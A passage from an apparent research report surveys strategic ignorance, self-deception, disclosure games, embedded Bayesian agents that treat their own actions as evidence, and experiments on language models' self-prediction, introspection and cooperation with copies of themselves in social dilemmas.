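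Ignorance can thus serve the same purpose as commitment, much as an agent in a commitment race may gain by binding itself before it learns what others have done. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) proves that in simple games where one player sends a message and the other has two possible responses, a receiver who can choose in advance how clearly to see the message does exactly as well as one who can commit to a response.

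When players' interests coincide, they have no such reason to avoid information. *Positive value of information in games* (2003) identifies a class of games in which more information benefits everyone. In these games, one combination of payoffs is best for all the players.

### Keeping one's later self in the dark

An agent may also want to keep information from its later self. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, study people who give too much weight to immediate pleasure. Someone who believes that smoking is extremely dangerous may abstain. If she learned that the danger was smaller, she might start, even though her earlier self would still want her to abstain. In their model she can learn the truth for free, but if she can't commit to her future choices, she may deliberately stop learning. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that every equilibrium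 with strategic ignorance is better for her successive selves than the one in which she learns everything.

Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, apply the idea to beliefs about one's own ability. A task takes effort *c* now and succeeds with probability θ, bringing a reward *V* later. A person discounts the future by an ordinary factor δ, and when it is time to work she also multiplies later rewards by β < 1. She then works only if θ is above *c*/(βδ*V*). Beforehand, she wanted to work whenever θ was above *c*/(δ*V*). If she learns that θ lies between these values, she will give up on a task she had good reason to attempt.

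For example, let *c* be 30, *V* 100, δ 1 and β 0.6. A student wants to study if her chance of passing an exam is above 30%, but when the time comes she will study only if it is above 50%. She thinks she is equally likely to have high ability, with a 90% chance of passing, or low ability, with a 40% chance. If she doesn't find out which, she puts her chance at 65% and studies, which she values in advance at 65 − 30 = 35. If she finds out, she studies only if her ability is high, which she values in advance at ½ × (90 − 30) = 30, so she is better off not knowing.

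Ignorance can also hurt her, because she may waste effort on a task she is likely to fail. If low ability meant a 20% chance of passing, studying without knowing her ability would be worth 25, and finding out first would still be worth 30. In that case, she should take an ability test.

In both versions the student knows her decision procedure well. She avoids learning her ability because she correctly expects to give up too easily. If she wrongly thought she had perfect willpower, she would see no harm in the test. The test would actually be harmless if she could bind herself to study whenever her chance was above 30%.

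Bénabou and Tirole also find that people with more confidence refuse information about their ability in more situations, because they have more to lose. People whose confidence is too low to motivate them to work have nothing to lose and should seek feedback. The model can explain why some people drink or prepare badly before a test, since failing then reveals little about their ability.

Forgetting bad news is less reliable than avoiding it. Someone who knows that she tends to forget her failures can't fully trust her memories of success, so even real successes encourage her less. Bénabou and Tirole show that positive thinking can therefore do more harm than good.

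A person can also choose ignorance that harms her later self. In an experiment described in *Strategic self-ignorance*, 58% of participants declined free information about the calories in a restaurant-style meal, and those at risk ate significantly more as a result. They used ignorance as an excuse to overeat, whereas the student uses it to keep herself working.

### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

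In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), von Hippel and Trivers argue that self-deception evolved to help people deceive others. Conscious liars may give themselves away by their behaviour, and lying takes mental effort. People who believe their own story avoid both problems, and others may punish them less if the truth comes out. Von Hippel and Trivers propose that the mind keeps some memories and attitudes unconscious, which would mean that people hide their intentions from others partly by being unaware of them.

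Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, tested part of this theory with 73 students who had just met. After one tutorial, the students predicted their own and each other's marks and ranks on the next assignment, earning £1 for each correct prediction. Students who overrated themselves tended to be overrated by their classmates. After adjusting for actual results, the correlation was 0.31 for marks and 0.42 for ranks, and it was no weaker about six weeks later.

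These correlations have other possible explanations. A single mark is a rough measure of ability, so the students and their classmates may both have noticed real ability that the assignment missed. Confident behaviour might also impress people whether or not the confidence is sincere. Classmates also underrated students who underrated themselves, which is harder to explain as a useful deception. Many researchers think the private benefits of a good self-image are enough to explain self-deception.

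Laboratory evidence on how self-deception works is mixed. Participants in *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load* reported less mental effort when deceiving themselves than when deceiving others. But in *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not*, a 2026 experiment, people who were unsure how well they had performed still showed signs of deception in their skin's electrical activity. The researchers suggest that these people had either told a partial lie or deceived themselves. If they had deceived themselves, doing so did not remove the physical signs of deception.

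The strategy works only if observers judge the agent's sincerity. As with Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent that is sincere but mistaken about what it will do doesn't fool someone who can read its decision procedure.

### When silence is bad news

Observers who can't see inside an agent may assume the worst, especially if the agent could have let them look. Suppose used cars are equally likely to be worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 or $5,000, and each seller knows their car's value and can prove it for free. If no seller offered proof, buyers would pay the average of $3,000, so sellers of $4,000 and $5,000 cars would prove their value. The remaining cars are worth $2,000 on average, so sellers of $3,000 cars would offer proof too. Buyers would then pay only $1,500 for an unproven car, which would lead sellers of $2,000 cars to offer proof as well. Buyers could then infer that any car still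 unproven is worth $1,000.

Economists call this unravelling, and *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) credits the classic models to Grossman and Milgrom, who each published one in 1981. By the same reasoning, an agent that doesn't prove it has a cooperative decision procedure, when it could easily do so, gives others reason to think it would defect. Even an agent with no way to prove anything loses when others can't read its decision procedure. Duclaux and colleagues' theorem about undetectable deviations showed that one unreadable player is enough to prevent cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

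Unravelling can fail if proof is expensive. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure remains an equilibrium unless the cost would leave some sellers worse off than if buyers assumed the worst about them. If proof costs $600, the seller of a $2,000 car keeps $1,400 by providing it, more than the $1,000 an unproven car brings. But this cost also creates a second equilibrium, in which the sellers of the two worst cars stay silent and get $1,500 each. If proof costs $1,200, the seller of a $2,000 car never provides it.

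Full disclosure can also fail because buyers don't know whether a seller has any proof. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that this is a common finding when the amount of evidence is uncertain and nobody can prove they lack it. Both honest and dishonest agents may then hide among those who have nothing to show.

Some agents would be worse off if they were fully known, even if the facts were in their favour. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) considers an employer who would offer a worker terms barely better than no job if the employer knew everything about them. The worker therefore wants to reveal some things and conceal others. Even so, in some equilibria a worker who can disclose evidence is worse off than one who has no evidence to disclose.

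### Disclosing only to those who cooperate

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) proposes a way to reveal private information without letting others take advantage of it. Its example concerns two countries that may fight over a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 100 and each side would lose 10 in a war, whoever wins. The second country is strong with probability 1/4, in which case it would win 80% of the time. Otherwise it is weak and would win 20% of the time. The first country doesn't know whether the second is strong or weak, and it makes a single offer.

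A strong country expects 80 − 10 = 70 from war, and a weak one expects 10. Offering 70 would leave the first country with 30. Offering 10 leaves it with 90 if the second country is weak and 10 if there is a war, for an average of 70. So it offers 10, and a strong country fights.

The second country could let in inspectors, but they would discover a weak point in its defences. Suppose an attack there would gain the first country 5 and cost the second country 20, while attacking the wrong place would cost the first country 10. If the weak point is equally likely to be in either of two places, the first country will attack only once it knows which. A strong country that admitted inspectors would receive an offer of 70 and then lose 20 in the attack, so it prefers to refuse them and fight, even though refusing makes it look weak.

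DiGiovanni and Clifton let each country submit a device like those of Kalai and colleagues, except that it also controls disclosure. The second country's device admits the inspectors only if the first country's device commits to an agreed division and to leaving the weak point alone. The countries might agree that the second gets 80 if it is strong and still gets 10 if it is weak. If strong, it then gains 10 compared with war, and the first country's average rises from 70 to 72.5. The inspection prevents a weak country from passing itself off as strong to get the larger share.

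If one player submits an unexpected device, the others punish that player and withhold their information from it, because the punishment may depend on keeping it uncertain. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that devices with this kind of conditional disclosure can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least as much as it could secure under this punishment.

They also adapt Oesterheld's grounded program to achieve the same result without requiring identical devices. With a small probability, the new program cooperates outright and also discloses its information. The programs have no information about how deep they are in the chain of simulations, so they can't cooperate and disclose only when they are being simulated.

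An agent that shows its source code to prove its commitments may also reveal its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest storing the code and the private information separately. Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's full code and report only what the devices allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

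Each agent must still show that the code it reveals is the code that controls it. DiGiovanni and Clifton write that neither current AI systems nor human institutions have the necessary transparency and ability to commit. Two neural networks trained by different developers might not be able to interpret each other's commitments, so neither would have reason to disclose anything.

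## Agents that include themselves in their model of the world

Agents that can't read each other's code can still learn about each other from their interactions. If they are alike, each can also learn about the others from its own behaviour, provided its model of the world connects that behaviour with theirs.

AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives simpler programs a higher initial probability. It updates these probabilities on what it observes and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It treats its own actions as inputs from outside, so it does not use them as evidence about which environment it is in. AIXI therefore resembles the video-game player to whom Demski and Garrabrant compare traditional agents.

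An agent can predict its own actions without treating them as evidence about what its twin will do. Self-AIXI, a 2023 variant of AIXI by Catt and colleagues, learns to predict its own actions and uses the predictions when it plans. But it updates its beliefs about itself only on its actions, and its beliefs about the environment, including its twin, only on its observations, so learning that it tends to cooperate wouldn't change what it expects its twin to do.

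### Beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe agents that do make the connection, which they call embedded Bayesian agents. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a universe, which gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as for everything it observes. A universe therefore includes a policy for the agent, meaning a rule for what it does after each possible history. The agent doesn't know which universe it is in, so it doesn't know which policy it is running either. It chooses as follows:

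1. It starts with a probability *w*(λ) for each universe λ, based on its history so far.
2. For each action *a*, it works out how probable each universe would be if it took that action. If λ(*a*) is the probability of *a* in universe λ, the revised probability is

   *w*(λ | *a*) = *w*(λ) · λ(*a*) / Σ *w*(λ′) · λ′(*a*),

   where the sum runs over all universes λ′.
3. It uses the revised probabilities to predict what would follow, and takes the action with the best expected result.
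4. It keeps the revised probabilities for that action and updates them again on what it observes.

In the second step, the agent treats its own action as evidence about the world, which makes it follow EDT. A CDT agent would skip this step and update only on observations.

In a game where players move at the same time, one player's action does not influence the other's in any universe. The actions are linked only in the agent's beliefs, because learning what it does helps it work out which universe it is in. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an agent's beliefs about its own policy are independent of its beliefs about everything else, it behaves exactly like an ordinary agent.

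### Playing against a possible twin

If an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma believes that its opponent will match its choice with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 and defecting is worth 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 3*p*. The agent cooperates when *p* exceeds 2/3, the same threshold that Lewis's formula gives.

The value of *p* depends on how likely the agent thinks it is that its opponent is like itself. Suppose it assigns probability α to facing a copy of itself, and otherwise expects an unrelated opponent who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Then *p* is α + (1 − α)/2, which exceeds 2/3 when α is above 1/3.

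Two agents can also discover that they are alike, as Meulemans and colleagues show with a repeated game. The agents are copies but don't know it. Each cares only about the current round, so neither has any reason to build a reputation. With the payoffs used here, suppose each starts with a 10% chance that the other is a copy. It also thinks that one unrelated policy in ten would defect for ever against a defector, and that half of the others still defecting would switch to cooperation in each round. The agents then behave as follows:

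| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Probability that the other is a copy | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | Defect |
| 1 | 17% | Defect |
| 2 | 25% | Defect |
| 3 | 34% | Cooperate |

Even mutual defection is evidence that the agents are copies, because copies always make the same choice, while unrelated agents do so only by chance. Once the probability that they are copies passes 1/3, the agents switch to cooperating and cooperate in every later round. At that point, cooperating raises the chance that the other cooperates by more than a third, which is worth more than the payoff of 1 that an agent gives up by cooperating. If they had started with a probability below about 4.8%, they would have defected forever, because two unrelated agents that always defect would explain the record almost as well.

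### Dependency equilibria and embedded equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers changing strategy assumes that the others will keep theirs. According to *Dependency equilibria* (2024), the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced an alternative, the dependency equilibrium, in 2003 to explain how cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma could be rational. It is a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions in which each player takes only actions with the highest expected payoff, where the expected payoff of each action is calculated conditional on the player taking it.

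For example, suppose two players each cooperate half the time and their choices match two thirds of the time. Either action then has an expected payoff of 1, so neither player has reason to prefer one over the other. The Prisoner's Dilemma has a similar equilibrium for every rate of cooperation, with average payoffs anywhere between 0 and 2. A typical game has isolated Nash equilibria but a high-dimensional set of dependency equilibria, according to *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025). Spohn warned that computing dependency equilibria "seems to be a messy business", as quoted in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022).

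The conditional payoff of an action that nobody takes again requires dividing by zero, so the definition uses limits, as *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) explains. Suppose both players always cooperate. Whether this is an equilibrium depends on which limit we use, even though the observed behaviour is the same. If we treat it as the limit of cases in which both players occasionally defect together, defecting is worth 0 and cooperation is an equilibrium. If we treat it as the limit of cases in which one player occasionally defects alone, defecting is worth 3 to that player and cooperation is not an equilibrium.

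Meulemans and colleagues combine Spohn's idea with learning. In their subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one under EDT given its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict everything that happens, though beliefs about actions the agent never takes can be wrong. In an embedded equilibrium, all the agents judge such actions using the same probabilities over universes, which reflect known relations between the agents, such as kinship or shared code. Mutual cooperation between known twins is an embedded equilibrium. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, but not the other way round.

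Unrelated agents can benefit from wrongly believing that they are alike. Each cooperates because it thinks that if it defected, the other would too. Since neither ever defects, neither discovers the mistake. They get 2 each, while two agents who knew the truth would get 0. Capraro and Halpern's players who wrongly feel transparent are in a similar position.

### What the agents converge to

The main theorem concerns games that agents repeat indefinitely while seeing every action. Each agent must assign positive probability to the universe it is in and to every possible history. Then, for any small ε, there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the agents are in a subjective embedded equilibrium, except that their beliefs may be off by up to ε. If they all share the same beliefs about universes, their behaviour also approaches an approximate embedded equilibrium. The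 economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that ordinary Bayesian agents approach an approximate Nash equilibrium under similar conditions.

Convergence doesn't guarantee cooperation. The copies that start below 4.8% also converge, but to mutual defection. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same point about ordinary learning agents, since always defecting is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

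The result is weaker still when agents don't know how rewards work or can't see everything. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. An agent might believe that departing from its routine would be catastrophic, never depart from it, and so never learn otherwise. Ordinary agents can have this problem too, but it may be worse for embedded agents because they can treat the departure itself as evidence that they live in a bad universe. Exploration could correct such beliefs but can be dangerous, as with Demski and Garrabrant's agent that always turns left.

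An agent could reduce its planning by looking only a few steps ahead and using its self-model to predict what it will do afterwards. As the self-model learns to predict these planned choices, the agent in effect looks further ahead. But Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with a fixed number of planning steps may never reach the best policy, which disproves a conjecture about Self-AIXI. An agent is guaranteed to converge to the best policy if it plans further and more accurately as time passes.

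### The grain of truth

An agent satisfies the grain of truth condition if it gives some probability to the truth, which is hard when agents model one another. AIXI's hypotheses include only environments that a program can produce, and no program can compute AIXI, so they don't include a world with a second AIXI in it. Adding that world changes the first agent's policy, which may then fall outside the second agent's hypotheses, and so on. An agent that models itself has the same difficulty with its own behaviour. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a version of AIXI that predicts its actions and observations together. This version can't be computed either, so its hypotheses don't include its own behaviour, and it fails to learn some sequences.

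A reflective oracle avoids the regress. It is an imaginary device that programs can consult about other programs that use the same device. A program can ask whether another program outputs 1 with probability greater than *q*. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than *q* and no if it is smaller. If the probability equals *q*, the oracle may answer at random.

This last rule prevents contradictions. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were greater than one half, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always output 0. If it were smaller, the oracle would answer no and the program would always output 1. The only consistent probability is exactly one half, with the oracle answering yes half the time. This solution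 resembles the random play in matching pennies. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) shows more generally that such oracles can find the Nash equilibria of games, and that Nash equilibria can be used to construct oracles for finite sets of questions.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses reflective oracles to define a class of environments that includes the agents reasoning about that class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach and constructs a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. Its strategies are limit-computable, meaning a program can approach them through successive guesses but may never be able to determine when a guess is final.

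Meulemans and colleagues extend the solution to agents that include themselves in their universes. They also propose a second kind of oracle, which answers questions about the predictions of a single ideal predictor. It stays closer to ordinary prediction by simplicity, but it requires all agents to start with the same beliefs and rules out planning over an infinite future. With either kind, all agents must consult the same oracle, which they list as a limitation and call a form of "precomputed consistency". The shared oracle in effect fixes in advance what the agents will believe about each other, and separately built agents could not rely on having one.

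### Why simple worlds contain similar agents

The oracle makes beliefs consistent, but it doesn't determine what probability an agent should assign to others being similar to it. Meulemans and colleagues derive an answer from the preference for simple hypotheses. A world with two similar agents is simpler to describe than one with two different agents, because part of the description applies to both. Real agents may share parts because they have a common origin, such as the same base model, or because they found the same solution to a problem.

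Suppose that each policy takes 100 bits to describe, and that each extra bit halves a world's initial probability. A world with two particular unrelated policies takes 200 bits. A world with two copies of one policy takes 100 bits plus, say, 10 for the instruction to use it twice, so it is 2⁹⁰ times as probable. Meulemans and colleagues use the logarithm of such a ratio, here 90 bits, to measure how similar an agent is to the rest of its universe. They prove that a prior based on simplicity links the agent's policy to its surroundings, whichever programming language is used to measure simplicity, and that for any given degree of similarity, some universes exceed it.

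They argue that simplicity therefore justifies a high initial probability of facing a copy. The numbers above don't support this. Two agents can differ in far more ways than they can be identical, and when we add up all the possibilities, the odds of a copy are only about 1 to 1,000. A preference for simplicity therefore gives an agent little reason to trust a stranger, but it makes the initial odds high enough for evidence to matter quickly. After ten matching choices, each of which an unrelated agent would have made half the time, the odds are about even, which is enough for cooperation.

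### Objections and replies

A causal decision theorist can accept all these predictions and still defect, because defection dominates. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends defection even between similar agents. In its example, two players choose separately, do not expect to face such a situation together again, and know little about how the other decides. An embedded agent might also defect there, because knowing so little may leave *p* below 2/3. The theories clearly differ when the players know that they are exact copies.

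Meulemans and colleagues reply that CDT is right for an agent that stands outside the system it is modelling, because its action is an intervention from outside. An embedded agent's decision is one of the events in the universe, so an agent that treats its decision as an outside intervention ignores evidence and predicts less accurately. This is a good reason to predict with EDT's probabilities, but a less decisive reason to choose by them, because a causal theorist can agree that cooperators usually meet cooperators and still deny that this is a reason to become one.

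The framework also offers an alternative to FDT's impossible suppositions. An embedded agent only has to consider universes in which its policy is different, and for all it knows, it is in one of them. This requires the agent to be uncertain about its own policy. If it knew its policy for certain, it would have no such universes left to consider and would face the same difficulty as the agent in the five-and-ten problem.

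A forum discussion of the framework, also titled *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describes it as a mathematically rigorous, embedded form of EDT. One participant notes that the agents still update on what they observe, so the framework is not very close to updateless theories. The agents would therefore take both boxes after seeing the million, as other EDT agents would.

An opponent can also exploit an agent's belief that the two are similar. An agent that thinks its opponent will match it 90% of the time expects 1.7 from cooperating, but gets −1 if the opponent always defects. In a repeated game, an agent that considers only exact copies and unrelated opponents would lose this way just once, because one mismatch rules out a copy. An agent that also considers partial similarity could take longer to learn. An imitator could match the agent until the last round and then defect,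 getting 3 instead of 2. The convergence theorem guarantees accurate beliefs only in the long run, so it doesn't rule out these losses in a single game or a last round.

The ideal agents can't be built because they are uncomputable. Meulemans and colleagues think practical approximations will probably lack the grain of truth, and they leave open how much of the benefit would remain. They see a resemblance to current AI models that predict both actions and observations, but those models learn by adjusting their weights to training data rather than by exact updating over possible universes. A simpler approach is to tell agents how similar they are. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds that language models cooperate more when they are given higher similarity scores.

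## What language models know about themselves and how they play against copies

A language model can use a similarity score without knowing anything about itself. An embedded agent needs some self-knowledge, because it learns about others partly from its own behaviour. Researchers have tested whether models can predict what they will write, describe the dispositions behind their choices, and notice something about their internal states.

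### Predicting their own words and choices

Laine et al. and Binder et al. both studied self-prediction in 2024. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Binder et al. trained models to predict properties of their own responses and took the results as evidence that models have privileged access to themselves. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), Naphade, Bhargav et al. tested self-prediction in models without such training. The models had to answer immediately, so they couldn't write a draft and read the answer off it.

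| Task | What the model has to do | Scores of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| **Word prediction** | Name a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of the answer it would give | 38–60% |
| **Ethical dilemmas** | Predict which of two actions it would choose after reasoning at length | 54–70% |
| **Prompt reconstruction** | Identify which of five similar questions led to one of its answers | 36–61% |
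| **Clues** | Write ten indirect clues from which a fresh copy can guess a secret word | 91–99% |

Guessing would score 20% on prompt reconstruction. The clue task was too easy to reveal differences between the models, and no model led on every task.

Naphade and colleagues had the models predict one another as well as themselves, because a high score on self-prediction doesn't show self-knowledge if an outsider could predict the model equally well. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.021).

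This advantage doesn't require a model to know its decision procedure. A model asked for the third word of its answer may begin computing the answer internally. In the dilemmas, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was asked to predict what it would choose after reasoning, its answers matched those choices more often than when it was asked to choose at once. But Naphade and colleagues found that asking a smaller model for a prediction spread its attention more widely over the text. They suggest that this leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, the better predictions may come from that analysis rather than from self-knowledge.

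Self-prediction can also appear as a side effect of other training. The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary words. Afterward, it was better at saying what its first or second word would be, although they had never trained it on such questions.

Anyone who can run a model can predict it more easily by giving a copy the same question many times and counting the answers. A predictor with the model's weights may therefore know much more about what the model will do than the model can work out before answering. According to Huttegger, this advantage could preserve the link between choice and prediction in Newcomb's problem.

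### Describing their own dispositions

A model that can predict its next few words may still be unable to describe how it generally behaves. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) mentions an encouraging result by Betley and colleagues, who trained models on examples of risky economic decisions or insecure code. The models then described their risky behaviour accurately, although the examples contained no such description.

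Ordinary tendencies seem harder for models to report. *Strangers to Themselves* tested twelve models from six labs on nine public benchmarks, comparing each model's description of itself with an outside view based on other models' behaviour. The self-descriptions were generic, and more capable models did no better. Betley and colleagues had asked about traits they had just trained into their models, which may have made those traits unusually easy to report. A generic self-description would fit most opponents, so it is of little use for judging whether a particular opponent resembles the model.

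Models may know more about their abilities than about their decision procedures. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* reports that recent models can judge how confident they are in their knowledge and act on that judgement. Such a model could be in the opposite position to Bénabou and Tirole's student, who knew her decision procedure but not her ability.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5 as unusually sceptical of what it says about itself. The model repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its statements against evidence of its internal states.

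### Noticing internal states

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) ran checks of this kind by changing a model's internal state and seeing whether its reports changed too. As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations produced by text in capital letters and subtracted those produced by a comparison text, using the difference to represent the concept "all caps". Lindsey then added this difference to the activations of Claude Opus 4.1 while asking whether the model noticed an injected thought.

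In one trial, the model began its answer by reporting an unexpected pattern related to loudness or shouting, before the injection could have influenced its text in a way that revealed the concept. When Lindsey used the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named injected concepts about 20% of the time, more often than other models.

Lindsey counts a model's report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends causally on the state it describes, and could not be inferred from the model's own output. The successful trials meet these conditions. A fourth condition is that the model must represent being in that state, rather than just becoming more likely to say a particular word. The experiments give only indirect evidence of this. Lindsey also warns that models may invent the other details in their reports, and that injection puts them in an unnatural situation.

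In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's previous answer and asked about it. The model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the answer, the model accepted the word as intended. The model apparently used its earlier activations to decide whether it had meant to say something, so someone who can edit those activations can give it a false belief about its own intentions.

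Models may also recognise their own text. *Strangers to Themselves* notes that the evidence conflicts. Some researchers found recognition above chance, while a test of ten models found that they rarely managed it. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that in 13 of 25 models with public weights, the activations distinguished the model's own messages from other text. Editing a few directions in each layer removed this recognition in the models where the researchers tried it. The edit also changed the role a model took in a game where nobody asked who had written a message.

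### Telling a model that it faces itself

Long and Teplica gave models written information about their opponents. In each of 20 rounds, two models received 10 points each and decided how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. A player who contributes a point therefore loses 0.2 points overall and gives the other player 0.8. Each player gets 16 points per round if both contribute everything and 10 if both contribute nothing.

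Long and Teplica had GPT-4o play Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick play Qwen3-235B. Each model was told to prioritise collective welfare, told to maximise its own payoff, or given only the rules. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent as another AI agent. In the other, it falsely gave the model's own name as the opponent's, so GPT-4o was told it would play GPT-4o. They ran 100 games for each pair of instructions in each condition.

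They then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts. This time they didn't remind the models of the opponent's name every round or ask them to explain their reasoning before contributing. The table shows how much the average contribution changed when a model read its own name:

| Model | Both collective, first prompts | Both collective, reworded | Both selfish, first prompts | Both selfish, reworded |
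|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

With the first prompts, the name made models with cooperative instructions contribute less and models with selfish instructions contribute more. In the second version, most of these effects shrank greatly and some changed direction. Long and Teplica made several changes at once, so the results don't show which one was responsible. The reminders may have contributed. Claude Sonnet 4 complained about the seventh reminder in one game, and it sometimes took the reminders as a hint to reconsider its strategy.

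It is also unclear whether the models understood the name as their own. In one passage of reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 inferred from the words "Claude Sonnet 4" only that it was facing another AI rather than a human. The models rarely mentioned playing against themselves, though some wrote that both players had similar reasoning abilities.

The false information raised the selfish players' scores. Based on the average changes with the first prompts, GPT-4o gained about 2.0 points per round and Claude Sonnet 4 gained about 1.7. When both models had cooperative instructions, GPT-4o's score barely changed, but Claude Sonnet 4 lost about 1.7 points per round, mostly because GPT-4o contributed less.

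Models played real copies of themselves only in a third experiment, in groups of four with identical instructions. Prompts either gave the copies' name or called them other AI agents. With cooperative instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when the prompt gave the name, whereas in the first experiment it had contributed slightly less. Llama 4 also contributed more under cooperative instructions but significantly less under selfish ones. Qwen3 contributed more under selfish instructions, and GPT-4o showed no significant effect.

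If all four players contribute one more point and the multiplier is still 1.6, each gains 0.6. When the experimenters truthfully told the models who their opponents were, payoffs therefore rose in some groups and fell in others. But the models learned nothing new about how they themselves decide.

### Identity and correlation

A model that learns it is facing a copy can expect its opponent to share its general tendencies, and it can expect their choices to be correlated. Knowing the opponent's tendencies can matter a great deal because models differ widely. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports that cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma across 25 models ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates come mainly from repeated games, where it helps to know whether the opponent tends to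 cooperate.

Models' tendencies also change quickly between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A model that relied on training data about earlier versions could therefore be badly wrong about itself and its copies.

In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, knowing that the opponent is cooperative gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate, but expecting the two players' choices to be correlated might. Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, separated correlation from identity by telling models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. They analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models cooperated as much with a correlated stranger as with a correlated copy,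 so their apparent loyalty to themselves was a response to the expected correlation.

This fits Lewis's view that what matters about a replica is how well its choice predicts one's own. It may also explain why Long and Teplica's results were erratic. They gave the models a name and left them to infer what it implied about the opponent's choices, and different prompts could easily have led to different inferences.

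Za and colleagues also found that telling models to be rational had opposite effects on different model families. This is less surprising given that decision theorists disagree about what rationality requires against a twin. Still, after observing a particular model in only five to ten scenarios, Za and colleagues could account for about half of the variation in its behaviour in new ones.

### How much similarity is enough

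*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* replaces the choice between "correlated" and "uncorrelated" with a similarity score from 0% to 100%. The game is a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The researchers tested nine models and sampled each decision ten times.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all the models except GPT-4o defected essentially every time, as Tewolde and colleagues had found. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, including 100%, and often treated the other player's choice as something it couldn't affect. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5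 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but went back to defecting at higher scores.

The models' written reasoning helps explain where the switch occurs. Many models treat the score *X* as the probability that the other player will make the same choice as they do. Most of these models assume that the other player will otherwise defect, so cooperating is worth 2*X*, defecting is worth 1, and cooperation is better when *X* is above 50%. A few assume that the other player will otherwise do the opposite. Defecting is then worth *X* + 3(1 − *X*), which raises the threshold to 75%. With the payoffs used elsewhere in this report, where cooperation is more valuable to the recipient, the second assumption gives the threshold of two thirds for playing a twin.

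According to a judge model, the players' own payoff was a major consideration throughout, and concern for total welfare was mostly absent. Arguments that similar reasoners will choose alike became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of explanations. These explanations are imperfect evidence because, as Long and Teplica point out, a model's written reasoning often doesn't reflect what produced its decision.

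The models paid much less attention to where the score came from. It made little difference whether the researchers said it was based on a test of moral judgement, personality, scientific knowledge or some other subject. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded the same way even when told that the score came from die rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised these scores as noise, but at a score of 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Some models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

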